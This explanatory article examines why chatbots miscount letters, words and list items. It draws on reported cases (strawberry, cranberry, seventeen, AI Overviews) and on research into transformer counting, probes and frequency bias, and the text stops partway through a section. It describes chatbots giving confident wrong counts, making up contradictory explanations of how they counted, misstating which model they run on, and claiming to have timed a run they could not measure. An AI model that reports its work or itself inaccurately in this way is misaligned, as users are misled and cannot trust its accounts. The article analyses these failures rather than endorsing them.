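# Why chatbots state wrong counts with confidence and then say they guessed

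## What happens when a chatbot is asked how many?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini is a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots can write essays and working software, but they still miscount the entries in a list or the letters in a word. They often state the wrong number in the same tone they use for everything else, and their later explanations of where it came from can contradict each other.

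This exchange is invented, but real chatbots have made each kind of mistake in it. A user pastes a list of 47 names and asks how many there are. The chatbot answers, "52." The user asks, "How did you count?" and the chatbot replies, "I went through each one." The user then numbers the names by hand, says that 52 can't be right, and presses for an explanation, and the chatbot replies, "I estimated."

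The chatbot's number is off by five, and it gives the number without hedging. Its two accounts of how it got the number can't both be true, and both may be false.

### Cases on record

The standard real example is the word "strawberry", which has three r's. For a long time chatbots tended to answer two, and correcting them did not always help. In August 2024 the author John Scalzi complained that you could argue a chatbot into answering three, ask again in the same conversation, and get the wrong number back. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces his post.

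On 28 April 2026 ChatGPT's official account on X announced, with the words "at long last", that the chatbot could now say how many r's are in "strawberry". Users promptly tried "cranberry", which also has three r's, and ChatGPT repeatedly answered one, according to 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) tested both words on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and got three for "strawberry" and two for "cranberry". When the reporter asked about the mistake, ChatGPT conceded it and blamed a simple "counting error". That phrase implies that a count took place and went wrong.

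Both outlets suggested that OpenAI might have hardcoded the answer for the one word it was advertising. Their only evidence was the pattern of answers, which another explanation fits about as well. By 2026 the web contained a great many statements that "strawberry" has three r's, and presumably far fewer about "cranberry", so a newer model could have learned the answer in training without a special rule. Under either explanation, a correct "three" for "strawberry" is weak evidence that the model counted the letters.

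On 8 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, a model for voice conversation. *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that when a content creator who goes by Husk asked it how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen", it said two. The correct answer is four. Another user caught it failing on "strawberry" as well. On 13 September Husk posted a new attempt with ChatGPT's voice mode, which answered three. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the chatbot spelled the word aloud letter by letter, including all four e's, and then repeated that there were three. It kept to that number through several corrections. When it finally answered "Alright" and Husk asked whether it now agreed, it replied, "No, it's still three."

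In the same video the chatbot presented itself as running on GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model. An OpenAI employee told Husk that the answers had actually come from an older model, GPT-Live-1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the voice model keeps the conversation going and can pass questions to a stronger model in the background when they need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. The employee said the voice model had not done this in the "seventeen" video. Husk asked why a user's objection would not prompt it to hand the question over, and the employee called that a "good point".

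The "older" model, GPT-Live-1, was only two months old. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) records that OpenAI opened it to outside developers on 10 September, three days before the video. The explanation matters for conclusions about GPT-6, since GPT-6 apparently never received the question. It identifies the model that failed but doesn't explain why that model failed or why it stuck to its number. It also means that the chatbot was wrong about both a word and itself in one conversation, and the user had no way to check what it said about itself.

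In May 2026, users found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of search results, also miscounted letters. Screenshots showed summaries claiming two p's in "Google" and two d's in "journalism", the second beside a correct spelling of the word, according to Financial Express' *Why Google's AI cannot spell 'Google'*. A summary for the name "Armaan" first gave two t's, then corrected the count to none. Shrivastava, in *Google AI Overviews draws criticism after failing to spell basic words*, describes a summary that correctly counted one p in "Trump" but then spelled the name "Trpum". Divya (2026) lists claims of one f in "Google" and one o in "Gmail". A Google spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that counting within words was "a known challenge for LLMs" (large language models) and that the company was working on a fix. PC Gamer's *'There are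 two 'P's in the word Google'* suggests, based on some testing, that the fix for the time being might be to switch off the summaries for certain queries.

*Google AI Overviews Character Counter Tool* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an interactive character counter that Google added to AI Overviews in September. The counter is presumably ordinary software that counts characters exactly. But it appears when people search for a character counter, which is a different request from asking how many p's a word has.

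Chatbots miscount words as well as letters, and ChatGPT did so from its early days. In *ChatGPT cannot count words or produce word-count-limited text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a 500-word essay on *Twelfth Night* with its length stated at the end. The length given was 538 words, but a word processor counted 355. When the user regenerated the response in tests like this, the number often changed.

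These anecdotes establish that such errors happen in current products, but they provide almost no evidence of how often, because people post a chatbot's failures far more readily than its successes.

### How the number gets into the reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The letters are not laid out in the model's input the way they are on a page, which makes counting them harder. PC Gamer quotes the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial as saying that the model has an encoding of what "the" means, but "it does not know about 'T' 'H' 'E.'" That is too strong if taken literally, since chatbots often spell words correctly, as the one in the "seventeen" video did.

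The model produces a reply one token at a time. For each token, it runs the whole text so far through its network once, which is called a forward pass. The pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which are successive stages of arithmetic, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how far the picks stray from the most likely token. The process repeats with the lengthened text until the reply is complete.

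For the list of 47 names, suppose, with made-up figures, that when the number is due the model gives "52" a probability of 22%, "50" 18%, "48" 15% and "47" 12%, and spreads the remaining third thinly over other numbers. The software draws once and gets "52". A second draw would give the correct answer about one time in eight. Two users who pasted the same list would get different numbers more than four times in five, and each would see only a single number in a well-formed sentence, without the percentages.

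Nothing in this loop requires the network to go through the names one by one. Some chatbots write out a count before they answer, or run a small program to count, and the number can then be based on that work. In the invented exchange, the chatbot does neither and replies only with "52".

The model receives a conversation as one growing text, although the screen shows two parties taking turns. Markers in the text separate the user's messages from the earlier replies, and the model produces each new reply by continuing the text. When the user asks "How did you count?", the text already contains the names, the question and "52". The same loop that produced the number now produces an explanation, token by token, from the same kind of probabilities. "I went through each one" is a very likely continuation because people who have counted something write that.

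The text contains the number but no working, which suggests but doesn't quite prove that the explanation is made up. Later forward passes can draw on the network's internal values for the earlier text as well as on the words themselves, so some information about how "52" was produced might in principle reach the reply. But a user can't tell from the explanation whether it did.

This explanation also makes Scalzi's complaint less strange. Once the chatbot has conceded that there are three r's, the concession is part of the text, which should make "three" more likely the next time but doesn't guarantee it. Unless its makers have added a way to do so, the product doesn't store the corrected answer separately and look it up.

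### Three requests that begin with "how many"

People use the same two words for quite different jobs, and a wrong number means something different in each.

One job is counting items in the text, such as names in a list, r's in a word, or words in an essay. The text fully determines the answer, so anyone can check it by counting, and a number that is off by one is wrong.

Estimating a quantity is different from counting. If someone photographs a plate of pasta and asks how many grams of carbohydrate it holds, the photograph doesn't contain the answer, because the amount depends on the depth of the dish, the sauce and the recipe, and the camera shows only some of that. A dietitian looking at the same picture would estimate too, and a careful one would give a range. "I estimated" is a good description of how to do this task. After a question about how many names are in a list of 47, it is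 an admission that the chatbot estimated instead of counting.

The third request is for a figure that someone has already established, such as the number of bones in the adult human body, which textbooks give as 206. The chatbot doesn't have to count bones, because the figure appeared many times in its training data, but it can still reproduce a different one.

The wording of a question doesn't reveal which of these jobs the model is doing. "How many r's are in strawberry?" looks like a request to count, but a model that has met the answer often enough can treat it as a request for a known figure. This is why swapping in "cranberry" was a better test than asking about "strawberry" ten more times. The early forum thread has a similar case. The user had ChatGPT write out the names of the numbers from one to twenty and then asked how many words there were. It got 20, which is right, but the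 last word on the list gives that answer away. (Pasted in twice, the list got 40, also right, and doubling would be enough for that.)

The same user then stumbled on an apparent fix, which was to ask for the number of spaces instead of words. For a text of 214 words, ChatGPT had given a word count of 325, but it gave 215 as the number of spaces, which was almost exactly right. On further texts, the space counts were "all over the place".

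### Three things "guess" can mean

When a chatbot writes that it guessed, or a user accuses it of guessing, the word can mean a random draw, an estimate from patterns, or an answer given without the procedure the question called for. An answer can be a guess in one of these senses and not in another, and people who argue about whether chatbots "just guess" are often using the word in different senses.

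Every sampled reply involves a guess in the sense of a random draw, including the correct ones. But if the model puts 99.9% of its probability on "47", the user will almost always see "47". The draw matters only to the extent that the probabilities are spread out. A model that always outputs the most likely token makes no random draw, and with the made-up figures above it would answer "52" every time.

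Estimating from patterns is like judging how many sweets are in a jar without counting them. The estimate depends on how full the jar looks, so a fuller jar gets a higher number. If the chatbot produced "52" this way, it should have given a much larger number for a list of 200 names. The estimate can be good or bad, and it may or may not involve a random draw.

An answer without the procedure is the broadest of the three, and its clearest example doesn't involve letters. Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue* describes another of Husk's videos, in which he asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time his mile run and told it to stop a few seconds later. It reported a time of over ten minutes and promised that this was "the real time". When an interviewer showed the clip to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he explained that the voice model had no tool for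 starting a timer. So ChatGPT cannot have measured the run, even badly. It may have estimated the time from patterns in what people say about running, since about ten minutes is believable for a mile, but that estimate would have had no connection with Husk's run.

A correct answer can still be this kind of guess. A chatbot that gives three r's for "strawberry" because that answer is all over the web has not counted the letters, just as a pupil who remembers the answer from the back of the book has not done the sum.

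Chatbots mix these meanings when they explain their own answers. In *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, why it had found only two r's. It replied that it had "incorrectly recalled or assumed" the number without counting the letters. Recalling a figure and assuming one are different processes, and GPT-4o didn't specify which it had used. It said only that it hadn't counted, whereas ChatGPT's "counting error" over "cranberry" suggests that it had. "I estimated", in the exchange about the 47 names, is more specific than either explanation. It implies that there was no item-by-item count and that the list itself had some influence on the number. Whether that is true depends on what happened inside the network when it produced "52", which the admission alone can't establish.

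## How can a model give a number without counting?

Someone who counts the names on a list looks at each name in turn and adds one to a running total until the list ends. Programmers call a repeated procedure like this a loop. The number of steps grows with the list, so 47 names take 47 steps and 470 names take 470.

A chatbot that replies at once with "52" produces the number in one forward pass (or two, if it writes each digit as a separate token), without going through the names this way. Each pass has the same number of layers whether the list has five names or five hundred.

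### All the names at once

Nearly all current chatbots use a transformer, a kind of neural network that keeps a set of internal values for every token in the text and updates them all together, layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. The first, called attention, combines information from each token and the tokens before it in a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. The second is a small feed-forward network that transforms each token's values separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's values to score every token in its vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities from which the software draws "52".

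The layers run one after another, so they could in principle serve as the steps of a count. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) considers a model that keeps an internal counter and raises it as the text passes through the layers. With N layers, the model can perform at most N operations in sequence, so it could count to at most about N, or some fixed multiple of N. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) conclude from the same limit, in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, that transformers can't count by their internal computation alone.

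That conclusion holds for counting in steps, but a total can also be produced all at once. If everyone in a hall puts a one-kilogram weight on the same scale at the same moment, the reading shows how many people there are, though nobody has counted them. Attention similarly combines contributions from many tokens at once. Boman notes in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (2026) that transformers can learn shallow shortcuts for procedures that look sequential, so a network without an explicit loop may still perform an equivalent computation.

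There is some direct evidence that models use this kind of parallel route. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered short records through long passages and asked models how many records there were. A transformer layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. When a model had to answer directly, some heads spread their weight over most of the records at once. The researchers then switched off the 32 heads that did this most strongly in Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model. This changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% when they switched off randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%.

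So the answer was an estimate from the records as a whole, and it was reliable only when there were few of them. Across twelve groups of models answering directly on short passages, the median accuracy was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty.

### Attention gives a share

In the hall, the scale showed a total. Attention takes an average, which is more like a scale that shows kilograms per person.

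Suppose a text has N tokens, n of them are the kind the user asked about, and an attention head spreads its attention evenly. Each token then gets a weight of 1/N, and the matching tokens together contribute n/N. Three matches among 20 tokens give 0.15, and so do six among 40. This makes it easier for the layer to detect how common something is in a text than how many there are.

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a text pasted in twice. The right count doubles but the average stays the same, so a layer with no information about positions gives the same output for both versions. Real models do have position information, which can give the network some indication of the text's length. If it has both the share and the length, it could multiply them to get the count (0.15 × 20 = 3).

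For that to work on long texts, the share has to be very precise. In a text of 20 tokens, one extra match changes the share by 0.05. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 50 matches give 0.050 and 51 give 0.051, a difference of 0.001. Computers also store these values with limited precision. In bfloat16, a compact number format that many language models use, 0.500 and 0.501 round to the same value, so a single stored share couldn't distinguish 500 matches from 501. (A model has thousands of values per token and may spread the information across them, so this alone doesn't make the two cases indistinguishable.)

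*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in text that repeats one token. The average of ten identical things is the same as the average of eleven. The paper proves that, if the influence of position fades with distance, adding one more copy of the last token changes the final token's values by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. Once the difference is too small for the number format to record, the model has to give both sequences the same probabilities, so its most likely answer to a counting question can be right for at most one of them.

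They then measured this in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. They asked it how many ones a row of ones contained and compared its internal values for rows that differed in length by a single one. At around 50 ones, the difference was already near the limit of the machine's precision. The values converged more slowly when the row contained varied digits. A list of 47 different names is more like the varied row, so this convergence probably isn't the main reason for a wrong "52". It may well matter when someone asks how many times a chatbot has typed "ha".

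### From a share back to a count

Yehudai and colleagues describe two ways a transformer could count exactly how often a given token occurs, and explain why each has problems.

One way is to build a histogram. The model gives each token in the vocabulary its own slot among its internal values, uses attention to gather information from the whole text, and reads the number from the relevant slot. This requires at least as many values for each token it processes as there are tokens in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, while models typically keep only thousands of values for each token they process, so vocabulary tokens have to share slots, which distorts their counts. When the vocabulary is at least twice as large as the number of values, there are always some texts for which the error grows at least in proportion to the square root of the text's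 length.

The other way avoids the shared slots. The token in question attends only to copies of itself, so with c copies each one gets a weight of 1/c. Four copies give 0.25 and five give 0.2. The feed-forward network then has to invert this weight to get the count, which is easy for 0.25 and 0.2 but much harder for 0.0200 and 0.0196, the values for 50 and 51 copies. Yehudai and colleagues prove that doing this precisely enough takes a feed-forward network whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text, but a finished model's width is fixed.

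Yehudai and colleagues' more general theorem doesn't depend on either method. Suppose a text repeats one word N times and then ends with one more word, and the model must say how often that last word occurs. The answer is N + 1 if it is the repeated word and 1 if it isn't. When a model represents a large vocabulary with few internal values, some pair of words must have nearly the same values. If one of that pair is the repeated word, a network with moderate weights will give nearly the same answer whichever of the two comes last, although the correct answers are N apart. Larger weights can separate the two cases, but Yehudai and colleagues argue that such solutions are numerically unstable and practically impossible to learn.

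None of this proves that transformers can't count. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can in principle express every counting property that a combination of polynomial inequalities can describe, such as whether the number of a's squared exceeds the number of b's times the number of c's. But this only guarantees that suitable weights exist. Training has to produce them, and ordinary training rewards predicting text, which rarely depends on telling 50 from 51.

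The experiments by Yehudai and colleagues suggest that training often doesn't find them. They trained small transformers to count in sequences of up to 50 tokens, and these models did badly on longer ones. They also tested four ready-made models with 2 to 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which had to answer with a number immediately. The errors of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 grew severely with length, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better but still got worse. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the difference to training on code, mathematics and logic. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways too. They leave open whether the same limits apply to the far larger models behind popular chatbots.

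### When the letters are inside the tokens

So far the things to count have been tokens, or at least separate items in the text. Letters usually aren't. A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network then receives three entries from its vocabulary, each identified by a number, and the number for "berry" doesn't reveal that the piece contains two r's. (The split varies from model to model, and some tokenizers keep a common word whole.)

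In this split, the three pieces contain one, zero and two r's, and 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Boman points out that adding the counts from each piece gives the right total for any text. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store how many of each letter every token contains and add those numbers. Counting letters is therefore still possible after the split, but it depends on facts about spelling that the model must have learned from its training text, for instance from passages that spell words out.

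Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge "token awareness". If the model is wrong about one piece, its total will be wrong even if it adds correctly. A model that took "berry" to contain a single r would get two for "strawberry", which is the usual wrong answer, although that match doesn't prove the error arose this way.

Their experiment from October 2024 tested how much the splitting matters. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, random strings made of a's and b's and asked it to count one of the letters, with 1,000 strings for each condition. In one format the letters ran together, so that the tokenizer merged two to four of them into a token. In another, punctuation separated the letters so that each got its own token. The model either answered directly or wrote its count out step by step, which is a form of chain of thought. These are the percentages of correct answers when it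 counted a's:

| Length of string | Letters merged, direct answer | Letters separate, direct answer | Letters merged, written steps | Letters separate, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 letters | 30.1 | 50.7 | 45.7 | 96.8 |
| 20–30 letters | 15.1 | 15.8 | 9.1 | 81.6 |
| 30–40 letters | 6.4 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 56.1 |

Separating the letters made the model far more accurate when it wrote out its steps. Direct answers improved on the shortest strings but hardly at all on the longer ones. For b's, separation roughly doubled or tripled direct accuracy on the longer strings, but only to 30.2% at best. Merged letters therefore make counting harder, but separating them doesn't remove the difficulty of counting in a single pass.

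*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, December 2024) reports a broader test of eight models on 10,000 words. Rare words and rare tokens did not cause more errors than common ones. This is evidence against a simple version of the spelling explanation, in which a model should know the letters of familiar tokens best. Errors increased with word length and especially with the number of letters that occurred more than once. To answer correctly, a model has to count repeated letters, such as the r's in "strawberry", but only has to notice a letter that occurs once.

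*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024), from the same autumn, reports no noticeable improvement when models received words as explicit characters, and therefore rejects tokenization as the cause. This conflicts with the gain that Zhang and colleagues saw on their shortest strings. The two studies used different tasks and models, so the importance of tokenization probably depends on both. In a more recent failure of this kind, ChatGPT miscounted the e's in "seventeen" right after spelling the word correctly.

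The tokenization account also covers only letter counting, though people often apply it more widely. Models miscount lists of whole words too, even though the items are already separate. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open-weight models lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many there were. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%, and random strings that split into more tokens weren't harder to count.

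Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, removed the problem of splitting by checking that each "apple" in a list of ten was exactly one token. He then asked five small models how many times the word appeared. Two answered ten, two answered eight every time, and one answered fourteen every time. Neither merged letters nor a lack of knowledge about spelling can explain the wrong answers.

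### The pull of common numbers

If the input leaves the count uncertain, something else has to determine which number gets the highest score. Some numbers appear far more often than others in the text a language model learns from. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this affects counting.

The longer 2023 version of *Embers of Autoregression* tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, could count lists of 1 to 100 letters or words, with 30 lists of each length. It estimated how common each number is from a billion words of web text. Accuracy was higher when the correct answer was a common number. In one example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but also gave 30 for a sequence of 29.

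Smaller numbers are both more common and easier to count to, so models could be more accurate on common numbers only because those numbers are smaller. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose numbers at least twice as frequent as a close neighbour and compared them with the numbers up to two below and two above. The average size was the same in both groups, and the models were still much more accurate on the common numbers.

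They explain the effect in terms of probability. The less clearly the input indicates the answer, the more the model's answer depends on what is likely in general. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a sequence of 29 letters alone supports "29" with a weight of 0.40 and "30" with 0.25, and that 30 is three times as common as 29 in text. Multiplying each weight by the number's relative frequency gives 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 for "29" and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for "30", so the wrong answer wins. If the input had supported "29" with 0.90 and "30" with only 0.05, the products would be 0.90 and 0.15, and "29" would win despite being less common. The network needn't literally carry out this multiplication, but the example shows why a number's frequency matters most when the list is long enough to make the count unclear.

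Later work found the same tendency. When Barbero and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to count ones and repeated words, its most frequent answer by far was 100. They suggest that it was doing a crude kind of subitising, the human ability to see at a glance that there are, say, three apples on a table. *RepProbe* (2026) tested how well models count the times an action occurs in a video. Their answers correlated moderately with how common each number word is (0.41, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and 13.7% of the answers were 10.

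OpenAI's o1 was the first model the company trained specifically to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up to the work of McCoy and colleagues, reports that o1 did substantially better on many of their tasks but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways.

However, how common a number is can't fully explain why a model gives it. If it did, models trained on broadly similar web text should favour the same numbers, but Ait Hou and colleagues found that they don't. Qwen 2.5 32B often gave an even number when the true length was odd. In one comparison, it got all its lists of ten right but only 5% of its lists of eleven, and its most frequent wrong answer was 12. For OLMo 2 32B, which is the same size, the most frequent wrong answer was 11, while Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were almost always too low. The eights and fourteens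 that Venkatesh recorded also look specific to individual models. When *RepProbe* restricted the video models to the words "one" to "twenty", one favoured "fifteen" and another "eighteen", neither of which is an especially common word.

Some small models give one number so often that their answers barely depend on the question. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several open-weight models were about as accurate at counting letters as random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. The Gemma and Qwen models among them answered "1" in the great majority of cases, whatever the word.

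### What "without counting" means

When a model gives a number without counting, it usually still computes the number from the list, in parallel, and the result is often close. In most of these experiments, the input clearly affects the answer. Longer lists tend to get larger numbers, and switching off the attention heads that attend to the records changes the answer. Even a model that answers "1" to everything processes the word it was given, though the word matters less to its answer.

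A number given without counting can also be exactly right. Two of the models that Venkatesh tested gave the correct total of ten apples while writing only the answer. If the internal reading of a short list is precise enough, it gives the correct number as reliably as a tally would, just as a good enough scale can give the number of coins in a bag. Models differ in their counting capacity, which is how long a list can be before the reading becomes too imprecise.

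This process isn't entirely distinct from counting. Each token's values can draw on everything before it, and Shan and colleagues found that the values at each record roughly reflected how many records had come before, much like a running total. But the values for neighbouring records overlapped heavily, and the model computed them all in parallel instead of adding one each time. A model that writes "1, 2, 3" beside the names before it answers, or runs a program to count them, follows a different procedure, because each step can start from the previous result.

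A direct answer of "52" for the 47 names most likely came from a rough estimate that fitted several nearby numbers about equally well and was skewed towards numbers the model tends to produce.

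## Is the right count somewhere inside the model when it answers wrongly?

When a chatbot gives "52" for a list of 47 names, it may never have had an accurate count, or its middle layers may have had one that was lost before the last layer. The answer looks the same either way, so people can only distinguish the two failures by inspecting the network's internal values. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to run. Several groups did so for counting in 2025 and 2026, and most found the right count inside models that were giving wrong answers, though they meant rather different things by "found".

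### Reading a count off the internal values

Researchers usually look for the count with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal values. Suppose a model had only two values at the position where it is about to answer (real models have thousands), and researchers recorded them for many lists of known length. They then find the linear formula that best predicts length from the two values. If that formula is "2 × first value + 5 × second value + 1", it predicts a length of 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 for a new list with values of 3 and 0.8. If the predictions are right for lists not used to fit the formula, the values carry information about length.

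Fresh lists matter because the formula has one weight for every value. With thousands of weights and a few dozen lists, it can reproduce almost any set of numbers, including random ones. Some researchers therefore also shuffle the lengths and refit the probe, to see how well it does when the lengths no longer match the lists.

A probe can pass these tests and still mislead, because researchers fitted its formula and the model may contain nothing like it. The probe may read the count from values that have no effect on the answer. Similarly, a passenger can estimate a car's speed from tyre noise, but the speedometer doesn't use the noise, so playing a recording of faster tyres wouldn't move the needle. To find out whether a model uses a value, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

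### Seven models, one set of lists

In the broadest of these studies, Ait Hou and colleagues had seven models count the items in lists of 3 to 15. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts, with 20 lists for each length and each of five kinds of item: common English words, rare ones, words from one foreign language, words from several, and random strings. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

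The models err in different ways, which a shared difficulty with the input can't easily explain. Qwen 2.5 32B, which often gave an even number for an odd-length list, was 40 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items than on lists of 11, 13 and 15, with all five kinds of list pooled. Gemma 2 27B was 24 points more accurate on the even lengths. OLMo 2 32B showed no reliable difference, and Llama 3.1 70B did better on the odd lengths. Given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models, a classifier identified the model 93% of the time.

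All seven models were also more accurate on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 points, although the longest lists of random strings took about four times as many tokens. Random strings differ more from one another than common words do, which may have helped.

Training after the initial pass over web text seems to strengthen the habits. On common words, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B had an even–odd gap of 47 points, and the version tuned to follow instructions had a gap of 77. A related model, trained to reason before it answers, still had the gap. But when prompted to write the items out first, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B both got 98% to 100% right on odd and even lengths.

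Ait Hou and colleagues then ran their probes on 520 lists of common words, 40 for each length. They took the last layer's values at the position where the answer begins and fitted one probe per model to the true length. They fitted a second probe to the number the model actually gave. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | Model's own answers | Probe for true count, all lists | Probe for true count, when the model was wrong | Probe for the model's answer, when it was wrong |
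|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58 | 93 | 89 | 55 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70 | 92 | 85 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89 | 96 | 86 | 44 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 40 | 94 | 93 | 40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39 | 92 | 90 | 67 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30 | 96 | 95 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | 98 | 96 | 76 |

When a model answered wrongly, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Probes fitted to shuffled lengths were right about 7% of the time, and always guessing the most common true length among the errors would have been right 11% to 26% of the time.

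The last column is a reason to be cautious about what this means. The network computes its next token directly from these last-layer values, so they must contain the wrong answer, or at least its first digit. Yet the probes recovered the wrong answer less often than the true count. How easily a probe can read a number is evidently a poor guide to whether the model will output it.

The probe may also be reading the length of the prompt rather than a count of items. In the paper's examples, every common word is a single token, so a list of eleven such words makes the prompt exactly eleven tokens longer. Transformers have information about position, so a probe could score well from length alone.

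The probes didn't work on lists longer than the ones they were fitted on. In Qwen 32B, a probe fitted on lists of 3 to 10 items gave about 9.9 for every list of 11 to 15 items, and was never right. But a probe fitted on all the lengths except one got the omitted length right more than 70% of the time for lengths from 11 to 14. The model's internal values seem to let a probe estimate a length between those it was fitted on, but not one beyond the longest.

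### Where the wrong number takes over

Researchers can also check which number scores highest partway through the network. They apply the model's final scoring step to the values from an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. This method, called the logit lens, is rough because the earlier layers' values aren't prepared for that step. Its advantage over a probe is that it scores the values the same way the model does to produce its output.

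In the failures that Ait Hou and colleagues sampled from Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B, the correct second digit scored higher than the wrong one in the middle layers, but the wrong one overtook it in the late layers. In one case, the list had eleven items and the researchers had supplied the leading "1". Qwen 32B's final probabilities for the next digit were 88.5% for "2" and 11.1% for the correct "1".

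They then tried to undo the late change by reversing and halving the feed-forward network's output at one late layer. They chose the layer that worked best on half of the odd-length failures and measured the effect on the other half, so that a lucky choice wouldn't inflate the result. The change corrected 20% of the failures in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of even-for-odd mistake. An early trial on eight Gemma failures had suggested a success rate near 69%.

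Even in Qwen, the repair broke more answers (182) than it fixed (84). If the layer were only suppressing a correct answer, reversing its contribution should recover that answer far more often and break fewer others.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes the stronger claim that, when counting letters, models compute the right count and then suppress it. It tested six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, on 10,000 prompts whose answers were evenly split between 1, 2 and 3. The models did little better than chance. Yet at the last token of the word, probes recovered the number of letters more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words not used to train the probes.

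Some of that information never reached the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, probes were over 90% accurate on individual tokens in the early layers and above 80% at the end of the word, but stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt. The logit lens showed that the final layer then raised the probability of "1", this model's habitual answer, by about 30 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, which spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers, the final layer raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 7 points. Models roughly three or four times as large showed the same pattern.

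"Suppress" may be too strong a word. The layer-by-layer figures come from about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly, so in every case a wrong number had to outrank the right one by the last layer. The figures show where this happens, but they don't show that the model would have given the right number without the last layer's changes. They would look much the same if a weak signal for the right number had been outweighed by a strong tendency to give another.

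Venkatesh did try removing the layer in question, in his experiment with repeated words. Llama 3.2 1B was among the models that failed, answering 8 for ten apples. From the first layer on, his probes explained over 99% of the variation in the number of apples. But he fitted them on only 13 prompts, which differed only in the number of apples, so here too the length of the prompt would have predicted the count just as well. Getting such accurate readings after a single layer makes it more plausible that the probes were picking up length.

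He traced the "8" to the feed-forward network in the fourteenth of the model's sixteen layers, and describes that layer as overwriting a correctly encoded count. But the logit lens showed 12 as the leading number just before the overwriting for every list he checked from 8 to 15 apples, including the list of ten. When he switched that feed-forward network off, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11, and its answer changed to 16 for lists of 12 and 15.

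Llama 3.2 3B comes closer to supporting the claim. For 10 apples, "10" was the leading answer until layer 26 of 28, where "14" replaced it. But "10" was also leading at that point for 11 and 12 apples. Venkatesh removed the layer's interference by replacing its feed-forward output with its average on lists of different words. The model then estimated the count fairly well. It was right for 8, 9 and 11 apples, but answered 11 for 10 apples and 13 for 12.

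The most persuasive evidence that this model had access to the count came from changing only the prompt. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the ten apples instead of spaces, it answered 10. This shows that the same network could produce the right count, but it doesn't prove that the network had the count in usable form when the prompt used spaces.

### Changing the count inside the model

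Short lists do provide good evidence of a count that the model uses. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B and lists of up to nine items. They copied the model's internal values for one item in a list over a placeholder in a separate short prompt. A question after the placeholder asked how many there were. The model's later layers then turned the copied values into a number, without the use of a fitted formula.

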